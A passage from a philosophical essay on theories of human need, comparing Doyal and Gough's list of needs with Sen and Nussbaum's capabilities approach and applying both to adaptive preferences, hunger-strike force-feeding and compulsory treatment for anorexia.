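| Protective housing | Significant close relationships |
| A safe working environment | Physical security |
| A safe physical environment | Economic security |
| Safe birth control and childbearing | Appropriate education |
| Appropriate health care | |

Something belongs on Doyal and Gough's list only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. In *Lists and thresholds*, Gough (2003) explains that he and Doyal left out sexual relationships because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. They included safe childbearing, which not everyone needs, because they considered the biological difference between men and women especially significant. Boss asks why they make an exception for biological differences but not for cultural or religious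 ones.

Meeting one of the eleven needs usually doesn't make up for a shortage in another. More education doesn't help someone who is starving, for example, so a planner who averaged the needs into a single score could hide a serious shortage. There are a few exceptions. People need more food in a cold place, so better heating can partly make up for a poor diet.

In the chapter *Physical Health and Autonomy*, Doyal and Gough (1991) looked for indicators of both basic needs that would work across cultures. They measured autonomy through its three components, using indicators such as mental illness. Calories are an obvious indicator for food, though the FAO's difficulties show that a calorie threshold can reveal little about one person. A unit for close relationships is harder to find, and words like "appropriate" don't specify the standard for education and health care.

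### How much is enough, and who decides

For each intermediate need, Doyal and Gough look for the smallest amount that produces the best attainable level of health or autonomy. They call this the minimum optimorum, or "minopt". If $H(x)$ is the level of health a person reaches with an amount $x$ of some good, then:

$$x_{\text{minopt}} = \min\{x : H(x) = H_{\text{best}}\}$$

This assumes that each addition does less good than the one before, until further additions do none. But Gough also calls the relationship asymptotic, which would mean that further additions always do some good. Suppose a district has 80 preventable deaths a year, and each new clinic halves the number that remain. Four clinics would cut the number to five, and a fifth would still save two or three lives a year. Somebody would have to decide when to stop building clinics. Gough accepts that this problem arises in health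 care and, to a lesser extent, in education and economic security.

For health and autonomy themselves, Doyal and Gough used the highest standard that any country had achieved, which in the late 1980s they judged to be Sweden's. They suggested Costa Rica as a model for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones. Critics objected that the whole world could not use as much energy as Sweden. Gough replied that if so, the standard would have to be lowered, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. He also conceded that a standard based on the best performers "hardly constitutes the independently-derived normative threshold" that he and Doyal had set out to find. They set the standard by comparing countries and could not have derived it from physiology.

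To work out the details, Doyal and Gough begin with what scientists know about the causes of health and autonomy, and what anthropologists know about how different societies live. They then want experts to test this knowledge against the experience of the people whose needs are in question, perhaps through focus groups. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they hope that well-informed people who debate on equal terms will come to agree. Participants can compromise over how to meet needs, but not over the general character of those needs.

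The Bangladeshi wells show why both kinds of knowledge are useful. A test could show which wells contained arsenic, but not how awkward it was to ask a neighbour for water every day. Experts and participants are harder to reconcile when they disagree about the same question, and Gough admitted in 2003 that how to do so "remains to be tackled". Participants can also notice what theorists have missed. Gough cites research on poor people's own ideas of well-being in a South African township and village, which drew attention to income, jobs, safety, sleep and free time. He says the list of intermediate needs includes all of these, but it doesn't name sleep or free time.

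Doyal and Gough also try to explain why other people must meet these needs. Every society expects its members to do certain things, and it makes no sense to expect them of someone who lacks the health or understanding to do them. They conclude that a society that imposes duties on people must guarantee them the means to fulfil those duties. But a society could also avoid the inconsistency by excusing people from their duties. The argument is weakest for some of the people with the greatest needs, such as those too ill ever to have duties.

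### The Bedouin and New York lists

People in different cultures may claim to need such different things that it's hard to see how one list could cover them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of members of a Bedouin tribe who say they need camels, pita bread, good copies of the Koran and swords, and young New Yorkers who say they need good internet access and reliable public transport.

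The usual reply is that everyone shares the same needs, and only the satisfiers differ. One way to test this is to ask whether a different satisfier would meet the same need as well. A Bedouin family that ate bagels instead of pita would be about as well nourished. A sword and a police force can both provide physical security. Camels and subway trains both get people to work or to market. Transport isn't one of the eleven needs, but people may depend on it for economic security.

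The Koran doesn't fit this pattern. We could classify it under education, but a believer could not replace it with another book. The believer needs it for religious practice, which Doyal and Gough leave out because some people live well without it. The philosopher David Braybrooke would probably call this an "adventitious" need, one that depends on a particular project or practice, rather than a "course-of-life" need, which nearly everyone in a society has. That classification seems right, but the believer would not conclude from it that the Koran matters less than the bread.

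The reply therefore works best for goods that people value for their effect on the body. Even with these goods, people may care a lot about which satisfier they get, as Atkin's migrants did when they gave up calories to keep eating familiar food.

### Whether the list is too thin to guide anyone

In *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book of the same title, Soper (1993) describes a dilemma for any theory of universal needs. If a theorist says only that everyone needs whatever life and the good require, even a cultural relativist can agree, but the theory doesn't specify what to provide. A more specific list of needs may reflect only one culture's habits. For example, Soper imagines Aristotle deciding that male citizens need good meat, wine and leisure, and that women and slaves need something else. Soper still prefers Doyal and Gough's project to relativism, because people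 who don't care about deprivation elsewhere can use respect for cultural differences as an excuse.

Boss thinks that Doyal and Gough don't escape this dilemma. Everyone may need shelter, but that doesn't settle whether they need permanent housing, or how large it should be and where. To get from a general need to a particular one, we have to add facts about the person, which Boss calls specifiers. For example, everyone needs health care and this woman has diabetes, so she needs insulin. A doctor can establish that she has diabetes. But to decide whether a family of five needs two bedrooms or three, we would need to consider local customs, and people in the same town may disagree about those.

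Boss also argues that if a woman's faith is important enough to determine which foods she needs, it may be important enough to create needs of its own, such as a place to pray. He concludes, more radically, that theorists then have no good reason to put universal needs first. He is right that a need isn't more important just because everyone has it, but there can be other reasons to put some universal needs first. Water, for example, comes before almost anything else by Wiggins's tests of badness and urgency.

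A planner could still use the list to conclude that the villagers with arsenic in their wells needed cleaner water, whatever their culture, and toxicologists could help set a limit for arsenic. Scientists can offer similar help with food, housing and dangers at work. For education and close relationships, the list is mostly a reminder of what to ask about.

Other theorists have made their lists of needs more specific by starting with social life. Braybrooke counted something as a basic need if people could not carry out the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker without it. His list includes food, water and rest, but also recreation, companionship and sexual activity. Braybrooke argues that the needs of parents count even for someone who never wants children, because people need a genuine choice about whether to take on a role. Boss reads him as describing what a society broadly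 agrees on at a particular time, rather than permanent facts about human beings.

David Miller distinguishes basic needs, which people must meet to live a decent life in any society, from societal needs, which they must meet to live a decent life in their own society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives food as an example of a basic need, and literacy as a societal need wherever technology is advanced. On this view, internet access could well be a societal need in New York. Miller's distinction makes it easier to say what people in one place should have, but someone has to study that society's norms first. Those norms may also be wasteful. If everyone in a suburb drives, a car may become a societal need there, even if a bus service could have provided the same transport more cheaply.

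### Well-being surveys and the cost of decent living

In 2011, the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener published an analysis of survey data from 123 countries. People whose needs were met tended to report greater well-being across world regions, which suggests that needs are not only a matter of culture. Meeting basic needs such as food and shelter was most closely linked to how highly people rated their lives, while positive feelings were more closely linked to social relationships and respect.

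A survey like this can't show that meeting a need made people feel better, since wealth or good health could affect both. Gough would also be wary of using it to test his theory, because he and Doyal define harm as disablement, not unhappiness. He points out that people adjust their expectations to their circumstances, and that a habit of modesty lowers reported well-being in some East Asian countries. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that such needs matter only in certain cultures.

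Gough's best argument for using needs instead of preferences is that we can predict the needs of people who are not yet born. Nobody can ask them what they want or watch what they buy, but unless human genes change significantly, they will need nutritious food, warmth and clean water, as people do now.

Researchers have used a similar approach to estimate how much energy and material a universal minimum would require. In 2018, Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min drew on Doyal and Gough's list and several other theories to define "decent living standards", a minimum set of material requirements for everyone. In 2020, Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues estimated in *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* that the world could meet such a minimum in 2050 with no more energy than it used in 1960, despite population growth. This would depend on advanced technology and large cuts in demand,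 though they say the resulting lifestyle would be more generous than many opponents assume.

More recent research also suggests that the world has enough materials and energy to provide the minimum for everyone. *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally* (Streeck, Veléz-Henao et al., 2025) estimated that bringing everyone up to the standard would add about 12% to the materials in the world's buildings, infrastructure and machinery. That would be enough only if the new homes and pipes went to the people who lack them. *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (2026), a review of 96 studies, found that providing everyone with the basics would take much less energy than people already use for consumption above the standard. The University of Freiburg's *Providing decent living standards for all is possible* (2025) describes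 an efficient scenario that relies on existing technology and realistic changes in lifestyle.

These estimates partly answer the worry about Sweden, because they suggest that the world could provide a more modest standard for everyone. They can't show that the list of needs is correct, since the researchers started with a list and calculated what meeting it would require, or that people would agree to the changes. Someone who heats a large house and flies abroad every year may accept that everyone needs food and warmth and still vote against a plan to provide them.

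## The capabilities approach of Sen and Nussbaum

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum agree with Doyal and Gough that a society should guarantee everyone a minimum, even if some people never ask for it. They disagree about what to guarantee. Sen and Nussbaum would give people the real opportunity to be healthy and well fed, and let them decide whether to use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach displaced the basic needs approach in global poverty policy from the late 1980s and underlies the UN's Human Development Index.

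### How two people get different nourishment from the same food

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, suggests judging people's well-being by their functionings and capabilities. A functioning is a state or activity that a person achieves, such as being well nourished, reading, or appearing in public without shame. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Food is a good rather than a functioning or a capability. People turn it into nourishment, and some bodies do this better than others. Capability theorists use the term "conversion factor" for anything that affects how well a person can turn a good into a functioning.

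Suppose two women, Asha and Meena, each eat food containing 2,200 calories a day. Meena has an intestinal infection, so she absorbs less of it, and she does heavy farm work, so she needs more. If $x$ is the calories in the food, $a$ the share a person absorbs and $r$ the calories she needs to absorb, the share of her requirement that she gets is:

$$n = \frac{a\,x}{r}$$

| | Asha | Meena |
|---|---|---|
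| Calories in food | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Share absorbed | 95% | 80% |
| Calories absorbed | 2,090 | 1,760 |
| Calories required | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Share of requirement | 110% | 73% |

Meena would have to eat 3,000 calories to get enough. If a doctor cured her infection and she absorbed food as well as Asha does, about 2,530 would do. Someone who compared only their rations would think the two women equally well off, and might not consider that medicine could help as much as extra food. Sen similarly objected to Rawls that two people with the same share of primary goods can have very different needs.

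Custom can also be a conversion factor. If Meena's family expects her to eat last, extra food for the household may never reach her. Sen cites studies from India and Bangladesh in which women and girls fared worse than men and boys in nutrition and medical care, though he also mentions research with contrary findings. A physiologist could measure how much Meena absorbs, but would have to watch the family eat, or ask her, to find out how much food she gets.

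### Fasting and starving

Sen uses the contrast between a fasting monk and a villager who has no food to explain why functionings alone are not enough to judge how someone is doing. Both may be equally short of calories, but only the monk could choose to eat.

We can put the difference in symbols. Let $X$ be all the bundles of goods a person could obtain, and $F$ all the ways they could use them, given their body and surroundings. The person's capability set $Q$ contains every combination of functionings they could achieve:

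$$Q = \{\, f(x) : x \in X,\ f \in F \,\}$$

The monk's set includes being well nourished and going hungry. The villager's includes only going hungry.

A government that cared only about functionings might see a reason to make the monk eat, while one that cares about capabilities has done its duty if he has food within reach. Focusing on capabilities also helps with the martyr, who was a problem for Doyal and Gough. The monk doesn't want to eat today, but he can still want food to be available, because without it he would be starving and his fast would mean nothing. Nearly everyone can accept a guarantee of this kind, including people who turn down what it offers, but there are exceptions. For example, a recovering alcoholic may prefer a house with no alcohol in it.

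However, options are harder to observe than outcomes. A nurse can weigh the monk and the villager, but she can't tell from their weights which of them could have eaten. She would also need to know what food they had and whether anyone would have stopped them from eating it.

Some options are also not worth keeping. The encyclopedia gives the example of a village about to get clean water. Nobody has a reason to keep the old polluted well open just so that villagers can choose between clean and dirty water. That seems right if the clean water is as close and as cheap as the old supply. But in Bangladesh the nearest safe well often belonged to a neighbour, so closing the unsafe wells would have taken away an option people had reasons to use.

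### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Almost anything a person could do counts as a capability, including buying a sports car, so someone has to decide which ones a society must guarantee. Nussbaum defends a list of ten in *Women and Human Development*. The last column of the table, which is not part of her theory, gives a rough judgement of how far physiologists could help to define each capability.

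| Capability | What it includes | Rests on physiology? |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age | Mostly |
| Bodily health | Good health, nourishment, shelter | Mostly |
| Bodily integrity | Free movement, safety from assault, choice about sex and reproduction | Partly |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression, pleasure, avoiding useless pain | Slightly |
| Emotions | Love, grief, attachment to others | Partly |
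| Practical reason | Forming an idea of the good and planning one's life | No |
| Affiliation | Living with others and having their respect as an equal | Slightly |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature | No |
| Play | Laughter and recreation | Slightly |
| Control over one's environment | Political participation, property, work | No |

A doctor can say a lot about what keeps people alive and healthy, and can describe what an assault does to the body and what happens to infants who have nobody to become attached to. But she has no special authority on whether people should be able to vote or own land.

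For each capability, Nussbaum wants a threshold, a level below which nobody should fall. If $c_{ij}$ is how much of capability $j$ person $i$ has, and $t_j$ is the threshold, a society is decent only if:

$$c_{ij} \ge t_j \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ and every capability } j$$

A society therefore cannot make up for hunger by providing good theatres, or for underfeeding a wife by feeding her husband well. But Nussbaum does not put numbers on the thresholds. She expects citizens to work them out, so her list would not help a committee choose between 40 and 95 mg of vitamin C.

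### How Nussbaum defends the list

Nussbaum (2001) admits in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that any list like this puts some of the things people want above others. In her book she looks for a position between two extremes: what she calls subjective welfarism, which counts all existing preferences equally, and platonism, which ignores what people want when deciding what is good. She thinks welfarism leaves no way to criticise an injustice that its victims have accepted, and that platonism shows too little respect for what people learn from their own lives.

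Nussbaum starts with what people need to live with dignity, then checks the answer against what informed people want. If the two agree, her list of capabilities is more secure, but its main support is the argument about dignity.

The philosopher Richard Brandt started from something like informed preferences, without appealing to dignity. He hoped to use facts and logic to weed out mistaken desires without making value judgements. One of his examples was a man who grew up fatherless in the Depression and, though now wealthy, still bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt thought the early deprivation had exaggerated the man's desire to save. Nussbaum objects that nobody can call a desire exaggerated without some view of how strong it ought to be.

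She is right about the hard part of the case. An accountant could show the man that he would never run out of money, which might change his mind. If he went on eating stale bread, he would no longer be making a factual mistake, and anyone who wanted to correct him would be relying on their own idea of a good life.

Nussbaum's best example of agreement between the list and informed desire comes from a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, where she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently not thought of themselves as malnourished, or of their surroundings as unhealthy, until a government awareness programme arrived. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and began to protect their food from flies. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered together that they were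 cleaner now, and she says they would not choose to go back.

This suggests that a bodily need can predict what people want once they know more. But Nussbaum spoke to the women after the programme and had no similar village to compare theirs with. The programme also taught a view of how people ought to live along with the facts about hygiene, so it is hard to tell whether information or persuasion changed what the women wanted. The well tests in Bangladesh are better evidence that information can change what people choose. We can't tell from either case whether informed people would also agree on the parts of the list that have little to do with the body, such as equal political participation.

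### Why Sen refuses to write a list

Sen has declined to produce his own list of capabilities. He thinks the right list depends on its purpose, so a study of extreme poverty might need only a few capabilities, while a comparison of rich countries would need others. He also thinks it would be too difficult to decide how much each should count. Above all, he wants each society to settle these matters by public reasoning, which a theorist's list could cut short.

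For work on poverty, Sen does propose "basic capabilities", the ability to achieve certain elementary and very important functionings up to some level. His usual examples of functionings include being well nourished and avoiding preventable disease, and Nussbaum's list covers both. Their disagreement therefore has little effect on what belongs in a minimum based on the body. It has more effect on how much a society should spend on that minimum when schools or courts also need money.

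Public reasoning works badly if the people who are worst off don't complain, a problem Sen himself describes. Observers have often reported that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would not understand the question or would answer for her whole family. Some scholars conclude that the idea of personal welfare does not apply to her. Sen replies that illness and undernourishment are bad for her whether or not she thinks in those terms, and that her silence helps sustain an unequal division of food and medicine. He expects politics and paid work outside the home to change how women see their own interests. That could take a generation, and a fixed list of capabilities would give them some protection in the meantime.

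### The widows near Calcutta

In his argument about adaptive preferences, Sen says that people in hardship who see no chance of a better life may learn to enjoy small mercies and stop wanting what they can't have. He thinks this is a sensible way to avoid constant disappointment. But anyone who measures these people's well-being by their happiness, or by how many of their desires are fulfilled, will underestimate how deprived they are.

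Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) probably published this survey as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Nussbaum repeats Sen's figures, in which 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows tended to be worse off than most people in health and nutrition.

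The gap is very large, but the figures alone can't show that the widows were wrong about their health. Showing that would have required a doctor to examine the same people. The widows may also have known they were ill and preferred not to tell a stranger, or the famine may have killed the frailest of them. The survey also asked about health rather than preferences, so at most it shows that deprived people can misjudge or under-report their condition. Sen needs a further step to draw conclusions about their preferences.

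Death rates don't depend on what people are willing to say, so they can reveal deprivation that opinion surveys could easily miss, as they did for women in India. Sen notes that women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care. In the 1980s India had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. With Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. This estimate assumes that Africa's ratio is a fair standard for India, which is open to question. But India's own ratio had also fallen, from 97.2 women per 100 men in 1901 to 93.5 in 1981.

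### When it is disrespectful to call a preference adaptive

Everyone adapts their preferences to their circumstances to some extent. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she does not think she is worse off for giving it up. The political theorist Jon Elster treated a preference as suspect if people formed it by ceasing to want what they couldn't get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Nussbaum replies that this would condemn her change of mind about opera too. She thinks an adaptation is a problem only when people stop wanting something they have a right to, so identifying the bad cases first requires a theory of what people are entitled to.

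It follows that nobody can identify an adaptive preference by psychology alone, and that a woman's rejection of Nussbaum's theory may be treated as evidence that her preferences are adaptive.

The philosopher Serene Khader worries that describing deprived people's preferences as failures of autonomy makes it too easy for aid workers to overrule them. Many such people are making trade-offs among the options they have. A mother who eats less so that her son can eat more may know she is hungry and wish there were enough for both. Khader still allows that some preferences can be criticized. When a preference seems bad for someone, she wants aid workers to talk with that person about it and to improve the conditions in which it formed.

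One of Nussbaum's own cases seems to fit this reply. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she took it for granted that nothing would change. She would presumably have accepted a rise at once. If so, she had an ordinary preference for higher pay but did not expect to get it. An economist who inferred from her silence that she was content would have been wrong, as would a philosopher who inferred that her desires had been damaged.

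The reply works less well for Vasanti, another woman Nussbaum describes, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now helps other women report violence to the police. Fear and lack of money may explain much of the delay, as Khader would point out. But Vasanti's idea of what she could demand from a marriage also changed, and she came to hold the new view firmly.

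Khader is right that labeling a preference "adaptive" should never be enough to justify overriding someone. The label is most useful as a warning to the observer. When people have lived with a shortage for a long time, their not asking for more is weak evidence that they don't want it. The obvious way to check is to make more available and see whether they take it.

### Whether capabilities improve on needs

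Sen thought that the basic needs approach concentrated too much on commodities, such as grain. He also worried that a focus on minimum requirements would weaken opposition to inequality in general. The philosopher Soran Reader defended the approach against such criticisms in her 2006 paper "Does a Basic Needs Approach Need Capabilities?"

The charge about commodities seems unfair to the theory, though it may fit what some agencies did. According to the encyclopedia, early defenders of basic needs counted employment as one, and Braybrooke's list includes companionship. The example of Asha and Meena doesn't require the idea of capabilities either, because a needs theorist can say that Meena needs 3,000 calories, or 2,530 and a doctor. Sen's point about inequality is stronger, because a theory of minimum needs doesn't cover how to share what is left once everyone has enough. Even so, a poor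 country may have to redistribute a great deal to meet everyone's minimum needs.

Sabina Alkire, who has worked on putting Sen's ideas into practice, stresses a different advantage, that capability theorists give people's choices and participation a central place, whereas a needs-based programme may treat people as passive recipients. Defenders of needs can answer that they too can offer food and let people decline it, or ask people how they would like to meet their needs, as Doyal and Gough proposed.

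This answer is fair, but it concedes that choice matters, and a theory that adds choice afterwards can more easily leave it out. Capability theorists, however, must also select which capabilities matter, because lacking the option to buy a sports car gives nobody a reason to help, while being in need usually does. Once Sen and Nussbaum restrict themselves to basic capabilities, they have to work out what people require for a minimally decent life, as needs theorists do.

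A capability theorist might want to give Griffin's scholars the options of exercise and a bigger library, but the scholars have money for only one. Neither the capabilities approach nor a list of needs settles which to choose, so it would be best to let the scholars vote.

### People who cannot use an option

A newborn can't decide whether to be nourished, and a bottle within reach does nothing for her unless somebody feeds her. The encyclopedia notes that capability theorists also count achieved functionings when they assess well-being, and with infants these have to come first. Nussbaum accepts that a government may require some functionings of children, such as going to school, so that they will have the full set of capabilities as adults.

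Needs theorists have the simpler account of why adults should feed a baby. She needs milk, and that gives them a reason to provide it, whatever options she may have later. A physiologist's knowledge of what she needs also can't conflict with her own considered view, because she doesn't have one yet. But even small children can make some choices, as Clara Davis's infants did once an adult had chosen which foods to offer.

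Adults who lose the ability to choose are harder to provide for, because they once had views of their own. If a woman is unconscious for a week after an accident, doctors can feed her through a tube and leave later decisions to her. If she will never recover, someone has to decide for her, and a guardian who knew her may remember that she dreaded being kept alive that way. With advanced dementia, it may be unclear whether a person is choosing at all. If a man turns his head away from a spoonful of soup, his nurse can't be sure whether he is refusing food, dislikes soup or has forgotten what a spoon is for.

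## Hunger strikes, food fortification and the charge of paternalism

Unlike a man with advanced dementia, a hunger striker can usually explain why they are refusing food, and wants the reason widely known. Hunger strikers know they need food, so their case is a good test of whether a need can justify overriding a refusal. Iodised salt raises the opposite problem, because most people who eat it have never considered whether they need iodine, and nobody asks them. Force-feeding, which overrides a person's choice, and salt iodisation, which bypasses it, are both paternalistic if the aim is the person's own good.

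### What starvation does to the body

Hunger pangs usually disappear after two or three days without food, according to Live Science, so strikers feel less hungry as their need for food grows. The table adds figures from the Department of Health's *Guidelines for the clinical management of people refusing food* (2009), written for British prisons and immigration centres, and from *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a strike by asylum seekers in Germany. The table applies to strikers who keep drinking.

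| Time without food | Typical effects |
|---|---|
| Within 3 days | Muscles weaken measurably and resistance to infection falls |
| After 3 days | The body breaks down muscle to make glucose |
| 2 weeks | Dizziness, a slow heartbeat, trouble standing |
| 2–3 weeks | A shortage of thiamine (vitamin B1) can start to damage the brain and eyesight |
| 6–8 weeks | Risk of death rises, even in people who were well nourished at the start |
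| 2–3 months | Average survival time |

People who are already very ill can die within three weeks of refusing food, and people who refuse fluids as well as food can die within one or two weeks. Infection or organ failure usually kills them before they run out of tissue to burn.

Ending a fast is dangerous too. When a starved person eats, minerals such as phosphate can move from the blood into the cells so quickly that the heart fails. Supplying the missing calories could therefore kill the patient, so doctors sometimes begin with less energy and protein than the patient's body is using.

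Some of the damage is permanent. Relias Media's *Neurological Consequences of Starvation* describes 41 prisoners who developed a brain disorder from lack of thiamine. They recovered from the acute illness within about a month of receiving the vitamin, but all still had memory loss. Strikers can lower this risk by taking thiamine, so knowledge of physiology can help even people who have decided not to eat.

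### What the Declaration of Malta requires

Under the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991), last revised in 2017, a doctor must first check that no mental condition prevents the striker from making an informed decision. The doctor then explains what fasting will do and asks the striker to say what they have understood. They must talk in private, because other prisoners, relatives or the authorities may be pressuring the striker. Every day, the doctor should ask whether the striker wants to continue and what doctors should do once the striker can no longer communicate.

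Doctors must not feed a competent person who freely refuses food and understands the consequences, even to save that person's life. The World Medical Association calls forced feeding "never ethically acceptable". The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that visits detainees, also wants the authorities to respect strikers' free choice to continue or stop.

These checks are a practical way to find out a striker's informed preference. Doctors have to repeat them because a refusal to eat usually depends on circumstances. The World Medical Association observes that strikers rarely want to die, though some are prepared to. Most would like to eat and have their demands met but, at least for a while, would rather fast than eat without a concession.

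Two British prisoners awaiting trial, Heba Muraisi and Kamran Ahmed, ended their hunger strikes in January 2026 after 73 and 66 days. They did so after the government decided not to give a £2 billion contract to the arms company they were protesting against, according to Fox's CNN report, *Palestine Action-linked protesters end their weeks-long UK hunger strike*. A third striker, Umer Khalid, was also refusing water. He stopped when he faced, in his words, "a choice between treatment and likely death within the next 24 hours", quoted in SOAS Spirit's *The Palestine Action Prisoner Hunger Strikes Come to an End*. All three changed their decision during the strike, so a doctor who had asked them only on the first day would have been wrong about what they wanted at the end.

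Starvation can also cause confusion and delusions, which make a hunger striker's last answers unreliable. The World Medical Association then tells doctors to follow what the striker said while competent, unless they have serious doubts that the refusal was voluntary or circumstances have changed radically. If doctors revive someone who then refuses food again with a clear mind, they should let the fast continue. English law similarly lets people refuse treatment in advance, provided they do so in writing, before a witness, and say that the refusal applies even if their life is at risk.

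### How states defend force-feeding

Britain used to force-feed hunger strikers, including suffragettes. In 1909, a court ruled that the Home Office had a duty to preserve prisoners' health, by force if necessary. Suicide was still a crime, and doctors who allowed it could be guilty of aiding it. Parliament decriminalised suicide in 1961, and in 1974 the Home Secretary said that prison doctors did not have to feed prisoners against their will. The High Court confirmed in 1995 that prisoners of sound mind may refuse food. Under Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Food Refusal Policy* (2023), staff cannot force-feed a striker who has mental capacity, "even if it is to save their life".

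Staff sometimes have to watch a prisoner die as a result. *Death of Mr Malcolm Ball* (2026), an official report, describes a British prisoner who stopped eating and drinking in January 2023. He said his symptoms made him want to die, and he refused treatment for them. He was not protesting. Staff watched him continuously and frequently checked that he had the capacity to decide. He died 11 days after they moved him to the prison's specialist care unit.

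Other authorities give more weight to the duty to preserve life. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that force-feeding to save a life is compatible with the state's duty to protect prisoners, according to *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017). The argument has some force, since prisoners depend on the state for food and medical care and may be fasting under pressure from other prisoners. But possible pressure is a reason to talk to a prisoner alone, and if the prisoner then confirms the refusal, it is hard to see how pressure could justify force-feeding.

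### Gabar Choli's hunger strike

Gabar Choli, a Kurdish film-maker born in Iran, was living in Los Angeles when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrested him in February 2025. A judge had refused him asylum but barred the government from sending him back to Iran. Common Dreams reports that officials pressed him to agree to go anyway. He stopped eating the following month to demand better conditions and a resolution of his case.

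ICE moved Choli to a detention centre in Texas and obtained a court order to feed him. From late May 2025 until it deported him to Canada in January 2026, staff fed him through a tube in his nose, often twice a day, while guards held him down. The Guardian (2026) confirmed the force-feeding from court records, which also show damage to his oesophagus, swollen sinuses and stomach problems. It could not corroborate some of his other claims because many records are sealed. The judge extended the order several times without ever meeting Choli, and denied his request for legal help.

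Choli's bodily need for food did not predict his choice, and he seems to have been well informed. He wrote to the judge that he was not suicidal and was using the only form of protest he had. On some Fridays he agreed to drink nutritional shakes if guards let him pray and spend time with other detainees. No one could have learned from tube-feeding him that he would take food in exchange for something he valued.

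It is harder to say whether force-feeding was good for him. He wanted to live, and he might have died without it. But he might also have ended the strike, or ICE might have conceded something. Choli says the ordeal damaged his kidneys and gallbladder and broke him mentally, yet he describes this as a sacrifice he made to stand up for what is right.

The government said the feeding was necessary for Choli's health, and the Department of Homeland Security says that ICE treats people against their will only to prevent death or imminent life-threatening harm. But officials also told the court that his strike threatened "the security and good order" of the centre, and accused him of trying to manipulate the immigration system. Keeping order may be a legitimate aim, but it is not for Choli's own good. If a court accepts that someone needs food and issues a court order to feed them, officials can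 use it to stop a protest as well as to save a life.

Choli's case may be the longest on record in ICE detention. ICE obtained orders for involuntary treatment of 18 strikers between January 2025 and early August 2026, though such orders do not always lead to force-feeding. By September, courts had authorised force-feeding in 19 cases, according to Europa Press' *Detectan 19 casos de alimentación forzosa para romper la huelga de hambre* (2026). In one, a judge allowed surgeons to place a tube directly into the stomach without the striker's consent.

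Democracy Now!'s *Guardian* (2026) summarises an earlier count of ten strikers, five of whom gave up at the last moment to avoid the feeding tube. Their choice shows only that they preferred eating to being fed through a tube, though someone who looked only at their behaviour might conclude that they had decided to eat after all.

### Compulsory treatment for anorexia

A woman with severe anorexia nervosa may be as starved as a hunger striker and refuse food just as firmly. Many people who would let the striker fast would still want doctors to feed her. If they are right, the reason must lie in how she makes the decision, because both bodies need food equally.

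In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, including unwise ones. To show otherwise, an assessor has to answer two questions:

1. Does the person have an impairment of the mind or brain?
2. Does it make them unable to take this particular decision when they need to take it?

The answer to the second question is yes if the person cannot understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, weigh it up or communicate a decision. With anorexia, the dispute is usually about weighing. A patient may know that she will die without food and be able to explain why, but be so afraid of gaining weight that this knowledge does not affect what she does.

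The Department of Health's guidance treats people with severe anorexia as legally incompetent to decide about feeding, but the Mental Capacity Act does not let assessors infer incapacity from a diagnosis alone. Even if a patient has capacity, doctors can treat her mental disorder without her consent if she is detained under the Mental Health Act 1983, and courts have accepted tube-feeding as treatment for anorexia. English law therefore protects a competent hunger striker's refusal more strongly than that of a competent patient with anorexia.

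The Court of Protection considered such a refusal in 2012. A 32-year-old woman known as E was close to death, was refusing food and had signed a document rejecting treatment. The judge decided that her obsessive fear of weight gain left her unable to weigh the decision, and that she had probably also lacked capacity when she signed the document. He allowed doctors to feed her by force. In 2014, another judge decided against forcing treatment on a woman known as Ms X, although she also lacked capacity to decide about her anorexia. Further compulsion might have prolonged her life, but he thought it was not in her best interests. So even when a patient is not competent to refuse, someone has to judge whether feeding her would do more good than harm.

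Psychiatrists have found it hard to separate incompetence from unusual values. In 2003, Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart published interviews with ten young women with anorexia. The women generally did well on a standard test of competence, but some cared more about being thin than about staying alive. We could treat this priority as a symptom, since it came with the illness and may disappear with it. But if assessors treat refusing treatment as proof that a patient cannot weigh the facts, no patient who refuses can pass the test.

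One way to avoid this circle is to ask patients later. Angela Guarda and colleagues (2007) surveyed 139 people admitted to hospital for eating disorders. At admission, 46 of them did not think they needed to be there. Two weeks later, 20 of those 46 had changed their minds. Tureka Watson and colleagues (2000) studied 397 admissions in Iowa, 66 of them involuntary, and reported that most of the involuntary patients later agreed that treatment had been necessary.

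This is reasonable evidence that many refusals do not reflect what patients would want once they had partly recovered. But more than half of Guarda's reluctant patients had not changed their minds after two weeks, and most people in that study had not been legally compelled. Patients may also tell staff what they think will get them home sooner. Treatment changes what a person wants as well as what she knows, so later agreement does not prove that the earlier refusal was a mistake. Agreement is more persuasive when it lasts for years after patients have left the hospital and have nothing to gain by agreeing.

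### Iodised salt

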